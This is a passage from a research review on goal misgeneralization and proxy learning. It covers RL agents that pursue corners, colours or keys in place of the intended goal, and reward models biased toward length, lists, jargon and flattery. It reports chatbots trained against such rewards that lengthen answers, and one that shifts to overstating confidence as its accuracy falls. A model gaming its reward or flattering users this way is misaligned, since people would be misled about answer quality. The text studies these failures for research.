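The 89% comes from 102 trials and leaves out cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the last game, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is the right policy when chests are plentiful, but half the keys in the test levels were useless. The agent sometimes tried to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

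*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure caused by a flawed reward function, unlike the previous game, where the reward was correct. An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function rewarded states that usually lead to success, so the agent earned reward by staying on the ladder.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often in the test. This result is not guaranteed elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy with the wrong goal can be close to optimal if such levels are rare enough. In the maze, the agent kept relying on location despite more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within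 a region in the upper right, and the agent used location until the region was quite large. A small region probably does little to discourage the proxy, because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) repeated the maze experiment but replaced the reward for the last third of training with a reward model based on GPT-4's preferences. Agents then did better in the test for most sizes of the region where the cheese had been placed in training, but not when it had always been in the corner. GPT-4 had compared runs in mazes with the cheese in random places, but these agents resumed training in the original mazes, where the cheese was still in the corner.

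#### Different proxies in one network

The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to go to the wall beside the coin. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right, which fits "move right" but not "go to the wall".

The training algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and shares its convolutional layers with the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same rewards therefore produced two proxies in one network, probably because the two outputs serve different purposes. The critic has to estimate how soon the reward will come, which the wall helps predict, while moving right requires much less information. A complexity measure for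 agents would therefore have to consider what the network uses a cue for.

### The colour channel and the random seed

An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue, so a network can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn every reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) argue in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that this arbitrary choice of channel explains much of the apparent preference for colour.

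Researchers trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze of 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. When 100 agents trained on a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, most of them strongly preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line, though others still chose the gem. Nearly all the agents could still navigate competently, so their training performance would not have revealed their preferences.

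Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference between red and green to the background textures, whose colours are unevenly distributed. On plain black backgrounds, the red and green tests gave much more similar results. An object there is invisible in any channel where its colour is zero, so the channel explanation predicts these choices:

| The agent detects the goal through | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line | Red line or green line |
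|---|---|---|---|
| the red channel | both visible, so probably the line | gem | red line |
| the green channel | gem | both visible, so probably the line | green line |

A green-channel agent that chooses the yellow gem over a red line may be unable to detect the line, so its choice does not show that colour influences it more than shape. The explanation still leaves a role for shape, which is the obvious candidate for what determines the choice when both objects are visible in the agent's channel.

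The table implies that agents preferring the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variance in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about both colour and shape. Of 100 agents trained on a red line, about half pursued a yellow line and half a red gem when they had to choose. This split remains unexplained, because both objects are equally bright in the red channel and a preference for shape should have favoured the line.

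Some proxies are too rare to show up in a small study. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Goals from an earlier stage of training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts its preferences. They trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different goal. In some stages the maze also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. After training, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. The 24 test objects, which included colours and shapes that had never been goals, formed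 276 pairs.

The agents' preferences were coherent enough that one score per object predicted most choices. If objects *A* and *B* have scores *s*_A and *s*_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses *A* over *B* is 1/(1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A)). Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

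On average, shape influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Agents continued to value their first-stage goals after training on a second goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation. The order of the stages mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

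#### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young describe each agent by ten numbers, *w*, in place of its 4.8 million parameters. An object is a list φ with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where the matrix *S*, the same for every agent, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature affects others. In a maze with two objects, the probability of reaching each is proportional to e^*v*, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1. Training without a distractor changes *w* by steps along

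$$(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{\top}\phi$$

where φ and *v* belong to the training goal, σ is the logistic function and τ is a fitted constant. Learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43.

With the fitted parameters and training run to this endpoint, the formulas give the following predictions for agents trained on a single goal:

| Training goal | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape | Neither |
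|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | blue cross, 56% | red diamond, 12% | 32% |
| Red diamond | blue diamond, 29% | red cross, 35% | 36% |

The agent trained on a red cross should mostly follow shape, while the agent trained on a red diamond should slightly favour colour. Brown and Young observed a stronger contrast, in which the red-diamond agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

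The model also explains persistence. A second stage of training changes *w* only in the direction of the new goal's features, so the rest of what the agent learned stays in place. If the two goals share a feature, the new goal starts with a higher value and the agent has less to learn. By the same calculation, a red cross starts the second stage at −0.04 after training on a red diamond, compared with −1.38 in an untrained agent, so reaching 1.43 takes about half as large a change.

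Brown and Young measure the error by the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, with lower values indicating a better fit:

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
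| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 | – |

The full model closes almost four-fifths of the gap between the random baseline and the best fit possible with a single set of scores per agent. Cross-validation on held-out training histories gave nearly the same error, 0.153, so overfitting does not explain the result. Leaving out the first stage made predictions much worse, which is further evidence that early goals persist. Ignoring the order made little difference, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation.

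Part of the fit comes from predicting whether an agent will reach any object. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut pairs, but in 79.0% once Brown and Young excluded the "neither" outcome. They also trained only one agent for each history. Given how much preferences varied with the seed in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, the averages over many agents are more reliable than the individual examples.

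### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent could hardly see the objects' shapes. The largest mazes had 25 × 25 squares, and the agent saw the whole image at 64 × 64 pixels, so each square was only two or three pixels wide. In 100 sampled levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. A visible object took up one to four coloured pixels. The 89% preference for the gem therefore reflects both colour preference and visibility.

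Brown and Young gave each square 16 × 16 pixels, which made shapes much easier to distinguish. Their red and blue objects also use separate colour channels, whereas a yellow object shares one channel with a red object and another with a green one. An agent trained on yellow can therefore treat a red line as a partial colour match, depending on the channel it uses.

The choice of shapes matters too. Langosco and colleagues compared one line with one gem, while Brown and Young trained on four shapes. In the fitted model, crosses have a strength of 8.9, rings and plus signs 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Researchers who tested only red and blue diamonds could have concluded that agents prefer colour to shape.

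These differences make the results compatible, but it is unclear which difference reversed the preference. The studies also used different networks and lengths of training. Shrinking Brown and Young's objects to two pixels and changing nothing else would test the effect of resolution directly.

### Which measures could have predicted the proxies

Almost every complexity measure predicts that an agent will learn to run right instead of seeking the coin, and to go to the corner instead of the cheese. A program for running right is shorter because it needs no coin detector, and its output does not change when the coin is moved. In the maze, both goals require the same path-finding ability and differ only in the destination. Specifying one of 625 squares takes 9.3 bits, while recognising cheese takes additional code. A theory based on learning speed would probably make the same predictions, so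 these well-known examples provide little evidence about which measure is right.

Keys and chests are harder to rank because neither picture is obviously simpler, but the policies as a whole differ in complexity. "Collect every key" has a shorter description than "collect only as many keys as there are chests left to open", which requires counting. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that keys are a less sparse goal. That can help early on, when an agent may pick up a key and never reach a chest, but a competent agent in the training levels collects one key for every chest it opens.

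On black backgrounds, a yellow line is equally easy to detect in the red and green channels, and most measures would rank the two equally. The agents' preferences between a red and a green line split roughly evenly, with many agents showing no strong preference. An equal ranking is compatible with this split but cannot predict what a particular seed will produce. On textured backgrounds, decodability could differ between the channels because it depends on how well the line stands out in each.

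Brown and Young's results are the hardest for program length to explain. A program can read an object's colour from one pixel, yet crosses, rings and plus signs influenced choices more than red or blue. Decodability is a better candidate, partly because it could explain why black, the colour of the walls, is a weak cue, but nobody has reported probing these networks before training. The cue strengths in Brown and Young's model come from the agents' choices, so they summarise the ranking without explaining it.

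### What is peculiar to agents

Because an agent acts by moving, position is an unusually useful cue. If the goal object never moves, the agent can earn every reward without recognising it. An agent can also rely on correlations created by other players. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents that judge the ball's height from that paddle and fail when the opponent behaves differently.

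Agents also create some of their own correlations. An agent that settles on one route sees only what lies along it, so a cue can look reliable there but fail elsewhere in the same environment. *Bad Habits* (2023) introduces the term "policy confounding" for this, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes the resulting failures from those that follow a change in the environment's rewards, appearance or dynamics. In a competing-cue experiment, a cue's predictivity therefore depends partly on how the agent explores the training levels. An agent that adopts a proxy early may stop visiting the places where the proxy fails.

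Rewards may also fail to penalize a proxy. A classifier that follows the wrong cue on a disambiguating example gets the label wrong, but an agent can act for the wrong reason and still succeed. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a language-model agent that runs an unnecessary web search, ignores the result and answers correctly. A reward that depends only on the answer does not penalize the unnecessary search.

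Discounting makes later rewards worth less, so it affects how much an agent loses by detouring to collect useless keys. Langosco and colleagues multiplied the value of a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, so spending 50 extra steps on useless keys would reduce the value of the next chest by only 5%. With Brown and Young's factor of 0.95, the same delay would reduce it by 92%. A stronger discount might therefore discourage agents from collecting surplus keys if some training levels contained more keys than they needed, but none of the three main studies compared discount factors.

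Researchers usually infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal or for a "device", which reacts to what is in front of it according to a fixed rule. They applied the test to constructed paths in a small grid. For paths to the goal's old location, the negative log-probability averaged 14.1 for a goal-seeking agent and 30 for a device, so the test correctly classified the behaviour as goal-directed. But they supplied the list of possible goals, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

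Describing an agent with a short list of goals can be misleading. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent trained with the cheese in the top-right part of the maze. When tested, it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right in others. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. In a follow-up analysis of four apparent influences on the choice, Peli and Alex, two of the researchers, found strong evidence for two and weak evidence for a third, and concluded that the fourth was a statistical artefact. According to the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers had expected a cheese goal and a top-right goal, so they dismissed behaviour that fitted neither as exceptions. They later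 concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two.

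## Length and style cues in reward models

In most of the games above, programmers wrote the reward. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of chatbots often train a second network, the reward model, to supply the reward. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. The reward model reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a score *R*(*x*, *y*). Training minimises the average over all pairs of

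$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big)$$

where *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the other one and σ is the logistic function. In words: σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer *y*⁺, and the loss is low when that probability is high. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, so any proxy in the reward model affects what the chatbot learns.

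A reward model can lower this loss by favoring longer answers when preferred answers tend to be longer. Suppose it ignores content and adds *a* points to the longer answer, which wins 60% of the pairs. With *a* = 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 at *a* = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so training on these pairs favors a small length bonus. At *a* = 2, the loss rises to 0.93 because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

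### How much of the reward is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then optimised chatbots against them with PPO. WebGPT's labels came from human annotators, Stack's from upvotes, and RLCD's from whether a model was prompted for a better or worse answer.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
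| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

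A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for about half the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt. To find how much of the gain from PPO came from length, the researchers sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few bins contained answers from both before and after PPO. When a stronger penalty kept the chatbot closer to its starting point, the share was 15%.

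The last row comes from chatbots rewarded only for closeness to a target length. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have favoured long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model pushes the chatbot towards more descriptive answers. A good win rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned to recognise quality.

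The correlation is highest on WebGPT, even though length is least predictive there. This is probably because the reward model learned little besides length, since its accuracy is only six points above that of always choosing the longer answer.

### Cues that do not separate cleanly

These datasets differ from an ambiguous training set in several ways. Length predicts the label only slightly better than chance, and people sometimes want a longer answer because it contains more. The only labels are the human choices that the reward model is trained to predict, so quality is not labeled separately. The network also starts from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to that pretraining.

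Helpful content usually takes more words, so a reward model that detects helpfulness will also tend to score long answers highly. A correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't establish that the model relies on length. When Singhal and colleagues discarded preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation on RLCD fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Planting a cue gives more control. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes adding a flattering prefix to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair has the prefix, that answer is the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test set, each answer has a 30% chance of having the prefix, so only 21% of pairs have it on just the worse answer. Accuracy on the whole test set would understate reliance on the prefix, and those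 21% would make a better conflict test.

Some real training sets come closer to full ambiguity by accident. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that features such as bold text and heading markers easily separated the two models' answers. Training on one such set gave poor results even though the answers were similar in length.

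### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built controlled pairs of answers for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting should be present in both. They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair.

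The researchers tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges. These favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, which people also liked, and most about jargon and vagueness, where disagreement exceeded 50%. The judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

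On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

### Newer reward models and AI judges

A preference for length can also reverse. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. The oldest model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the length preference, did so more often when it was concise. On a broader benchmark,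 the newer models' rewards still correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.47), perhaps because longer answers there are often better.

The newer models also kept other biases. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The newer models then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 58% of cases. An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" made them less likely to favour a correct answer.

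When language models act as judges, their measured length bias depends on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports length-bias scores below 0.011 for 21 judges on a standard set of conversations and suggests that the bias has shrunk over two generations of models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to answers. Three judges favoured the padded version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude favoured the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Low scores on ordinary conversations may therefore not hold for deliberately padded answers.

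It also matters whether the cue is in the better or the worse answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that padding the worse answer can expose only judges that reward padding, so they also padded the better answer to expose judges that punish it. They tested seven language models and eight "typed decision models", which output a probability for each option instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The decision models were more biased than the 2026 language models.

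### Removing the length cue

Researchers have tried to remove the cue from the training data, from the reward model's activations and from the final score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested some of these corrections and added an experiment with a length penalty.

| Correction | Intended effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the training pairs by length (Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT) | correlation with length 0.72 → −0.13 | accuracy 61.5% → 52.6% |
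| Add pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | average gap between model and human preference rates 20.5 → 10.0 points | disagreement with people on lists 12.6% → 17.3%, on flattery 40.6% → 44.4% |
| Remove one direction from the activations (Fein and colleagues) | average size of the correlation, same prompt, 0.10 → 0.04 | benchmark accuracy 70.1% → 69.3% |
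| Subtract a fitted length curve from the score (Huang and colleagues' method, retested by Lamparth and colleagues) | average size of the correlation across prompts 0.316 → 0.037 | correlation for the same prompt ended up negative in all four newer models (it was already negative in one) |
| Penalise length while training the chatbot (Lamparth and colleagues) | 204 → 170 tokens | accuracy on open factual questions 56% → 41% |

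Part of the accuracy lost through balancing is unavoidable, because longer answers are still preferred more often in the test data and discarding pairs leaves fewer to learn from.

The fitted curve removed the correlation across prompts, but a chatbot's training compares answers to the same prompt, and there the curve overcorrected. Fein and colleagues removed the length direction by taking the difference between the average activations for wordy and concise correct answers, then deleting that component from every activation. The same method failed for flattery. In one model tested on maths, it cut agreement with correct suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6% and raised agreement with wrong ones from 75.6% to 88.7%.

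The length penalty made the chatbot state higher confidence as its accuracy fell, although its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty neither raised its stated confidence nor lowered its accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the chatbot shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, which also raises reward-model scores. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which could account for some of the lost accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts reliance to another cue, because the outcome depends on the chatbot being trained. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

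### Biased labels or over-reliance

A reward model can favour length because its training labels are biased towards longer responses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example with flattery. A language model labelled the pairs under written principles that discourage flattery, but the reward model fitted to its choices still gave flattery a positive weight. The reward model had accurately learned a bias in the labels. Over-reliance is a different fault, in which the reward model gives a cue more weight than the labels justify.

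How often a model chooses the longer answer doesn't show whether it over-relies on length or gives length only the weight the labels justify. In the example at the start of this section, the bonus of 0.41 is exactly what the labels justify. But a model with this bonus chooses the longer of two otherwise equal answers every time, while people choose it 60% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues count choices this way in their preference rates, so part of the gap they report between models and people could arise without any over-reliance. Comparing the model's average *probability* for the longer answer with the human rate would be a fairer test.

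A cue can also stand in for something people value. Jargon correlated more positively with human choices in the training data than in the controlled pairs, possibly because it often accompanies expertise. A reward model that treats jargon as a sign of expertise would predict the training labels well but fail on the controlled pairs, where both responses have the same content. That explanation doesn't work for vagueness, whose correlation with human choices was about the same in both sets.

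The best evidence of over-reliance comes from Singhal and colleagues. They added training pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer to a different prompt. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. The original model had apparently relied on length more than it needed to to predict the labels. But the correlation would also fall if the new model kept the same bonus for length and learned other cues as well. Most of the original models' confident mistakes on training pairs also favoured the longer answer. Length predicts the label correctly 56% of the time, which does not justify such confidence unless it is much more reliable when the difference in length is large.

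### What the complexity measures predict

Nearly every measure ranks length as simpler than quality. Length is a sum over tokens, so it is linear in the input, and a short program can compute it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) models the effect of length on reward with a network of about 6,400 parameters, while the reward models have 7 or 9 billion. As with film reviews, replacing one word can ruin an answer without changing its length. Because nearly all the measures agree, a competition between length and quality provides little evidence about which measure is right, as with colour and shape.

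Researchers have only partly measured the decodability of these cues. *LARFT* (2026) reports that a probe can read the length of a finished answer from a language model's second layer. In trained reward models, Fein and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate wordy from concise answers with a score of up to 1.00, where chance is 0.5. The same method scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at separating agreement with a user's wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. Because that second contrast depends on correctness, these results come closest to comparing length with quality. But Fein and colleagues measured both scores after training on preferences, so neither was a prediction of which cue the models would adopt.

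Marty and colleagues' two-part code suggests why the WebGPT reward model relies so heavily on length. A length rule that is right 55.7% of the time saves 0.009 bits per label, or about 180 bits over the 19,600 pairs. If the reward model were equally confident on every pair, its accuracy of 61.5% would save about 750 bits. Cues other than length would therefore be worth learning only if they took fewer than about 570 bits to describe, the difference between the two savings. The same calculation gives a limit of about 9,000 bits for each of the other two datasets, where the correlation with length is lower. This is a rough estimate from three datasets, and none of these papers measures how many bits a pre-trained network needs to learn a quality cue.

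Maths answers would allow that measurement because their correctness is easy to check. An experimenter could estimate one prequential code length on pairs where only answer length predicts the label and another on pairs where only correctness does. The two estimates could then be used to predict how much data a reward model needs before it switches from length to correctness. To separate the effects of program length and decodability, the experimenter could plant two cues, an even word count and a flattering tone, that always agree in training. A very short program can check whether a word count is even, but a pre-trained network probably represents flattery much more clearly.

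## How many disambiguating examples move a network off a proxy

A conflict test shows which cue a network follows, but not how strongly it prefers that cue. To measure this, an experimenter can start with an ambiguous training set, replace more and more of it with disambiguating examples that contradict the proxy, and repeat the conflict test each time. The measure is the number or share of these examples at which the network stops following the proxy. Two networks that both follow the proxy on ambiguous data may need very different numbers of disambiguating examples to stop, such as ten and a thousand.

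### Share and count

Ten contradicting examples in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million are both a share of 0.1%, but they need not have the same effect. Suppose a network always follows the proxy and gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, the best setting for a proxy that is wrong 0.1% of the time. Its average loss per example is

$$-0.999\log_2 0.999-0.001\log_2 0.001=0.0114\text{ bits}$$

This adds up to 114 bits over 10,000 examples and 11,400 bits over a million. If the intended cue takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the proxy, a learner that minimises total description length will ignore the exceptions in the smaller set and adopt the intended cue in the larger one. The crossover formula of Marty and colleagues gives the point at which the switch pays:

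| Share that contradicts the proxy | Average loss from ignoring it, in bits | Training examples needed | Disambiguating examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 175,000 | 175 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 24,800 | 248 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 4,260 | 426 |

A hundredfold increase in the share raises the number of disambiguating examples needed by a factor of only 2.4, so for this learner the number matters much more than the share.

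If learning speed determines which cue a network adopts, the share of disambiguating examples matters more than their number. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, a proxy that is wrong 1% of the time reduces the gradient for the second cue to 4% of its normal size, and one that is wrong 0.1% of the time reduces it to 0.4%, however large the training set is. Varying the size of the training set at a fixed share would help to separate the two accounts, but most experiments keep the size roughly fixed, so the share and the number rise together. Neither calculation accounts for a network that memorises the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks did.

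### Surface and linguistic cues in RoBERTa

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how pretraining changes the number of disambiguating examples needed in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They paired four linguistic cues with five surface cues to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic cues include whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence contains an adjective. The surface cues include sentence length, the presence of "the", and title case. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb in "-ing" and contains "the", while every sentence with label 0 has neither.

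Researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words, and also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 fine-tuning sentences (about 10, 30 or 100) with sentences in which the cues indicate different labels and the linguistic cue indicates the correct one.

| Words of pretraining | Share at which the linguistic cue began to win |
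|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | the change was already under way at 0% |

Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on each cue alone, as a control, and left out the runs that failed. Most models passed, including many that followed the surface cue when either cue fit the training data. They conclude that models learn to represent linguistic cues early in pretraining but need far more text to start preferring them. But the controls measure accuracy after fine-tuning on thousands of sentences, so they could miss large differences in how many sentences a model needs to learn a cue. A prequential code might show that the linguistic cues became steadily easier to learn as pretraining continued.

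The surface cues differed in strength. Without disambiguating examples, most models preferred the linguistic cue to sentence length, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic cues. Sensitivity to word replacement predicts the opposite, because length again has zero sensitivity, whereas a single lower-case replacement can break title case. Program length does not explain the difference, since counting words and checking capitals each take one line of code. Decodability might, because almost any word in a title-case sentence reveals the cue, but testing this would require probing the models before fine-tuning.

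### Counterexamples to word overlap

Adding examples like those in HANS to the MNLI training set largely stopped models from relying on word overlap. The first experiment to do this added a very large number of examples, 30,000 pairs or about 8% of the size of MNLI, built from the same 30 sentence patterns as the test. When some patterns were withheld from the added data, BERT still did well on sentences from withheld patterns that opened with an adverb. But it scored 0% on withheld passives whose hypothesis followed from the premise, probably because all the passives left in the added data had the opposite label.

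Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried far fewer examples. They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled the result as not entailed. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each set. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table gives accuracy on HANS.

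| Type of pair | Heuristic wrong, none added | Heuristic wrong, 405 added | Heuristic wrong, 1,215 added | Heuristic right, none added | Heuristic right, 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 77% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Passives | 1% | 29% | 13% | 100% | 67% |
| All lexical overlap | 28% | 71% | 73% | 96% | 77% |
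| Subsequence | 5% | 25% | 23% | 99% | 85% |
| Constituent | 13% | 23% | 18% | 99% | 97% |

Accuracy on swapped sentences was 53% with 101 added pairs and perfect with 405, about 0.1% of the training set. Tripling that number made little difference. Accuracy also improved on relative clauses, although every added pair was a simple swap. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented the relevant syntax and needed only a few examples to start using it.

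The gains on the other two heuristics are smaller than they look. Accuracy fell on pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, so part of each gain comes from answering "not entailed" more often. Averaged equally over both halves of HANS, accuracy after adding 1,215 pairs rose from 62% to 75% on lexical overlap, but only from 52% to 54% on subsequences and from 56% to 58% on constituents.

The results on passives suggest that BERT may partly have exchanged one proxy for another. After 1,215 additions, it accepted 87% of the passive pairs it should have rejected and only 67% of those it should have accepted. A network can reject all the added swaps by checking whether the shared words appear in a new order, but that rule gives the wrong answer for both kinds of passive. It rejects "The tourists supported the authors" after "The authors were supported by the tourists", and it accepts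 "The senators helped the managers" after "The senators were helped by the managers". It also would not help with subsequences and constituents, which keep the original order. But word order cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", which have the same order.

### Dropping the proxy without adopting the intended cue

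Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested whether a network that abandons a proxy goes on to adopt the intended cue. They used the number sequences and four target cues that Lovering and colleagues later used. The proxy was the presence of the number 2. Each of the initial 200,000 sequences contained both the target and the proxy, or neither. They then added up to 100,000 sequences with only the proxy (label 0) and up to 100,000 with only the target (label 1).

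Target-only and proxy-only examples rule out different mistakes. A network that answers 1 only when *both* cues are present fits every proxy-only example, so those examples cannot show that the target alone is enough. In the experiments, adding proxy-only examples improved accuracy on proxy-only tests but had no significant effect on target-only tests overall. When the target was two equal neighbours and the training set had at most ten target-only examples, the error on target-only tests stayed the same however many proxy-only examples were added.

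Target-only examples can be hard to obtain. In language inference, templates can produce any number of pairs with overlapping words and no entailment, but a person probably has to write an entailed hypothesis that shares no words with its premise. Min and colleagues' swaps are proxy-only examples. Warstadt and colleagues' disambiguating sentences include both kinds, so a rule that requires both cues would not fit them.

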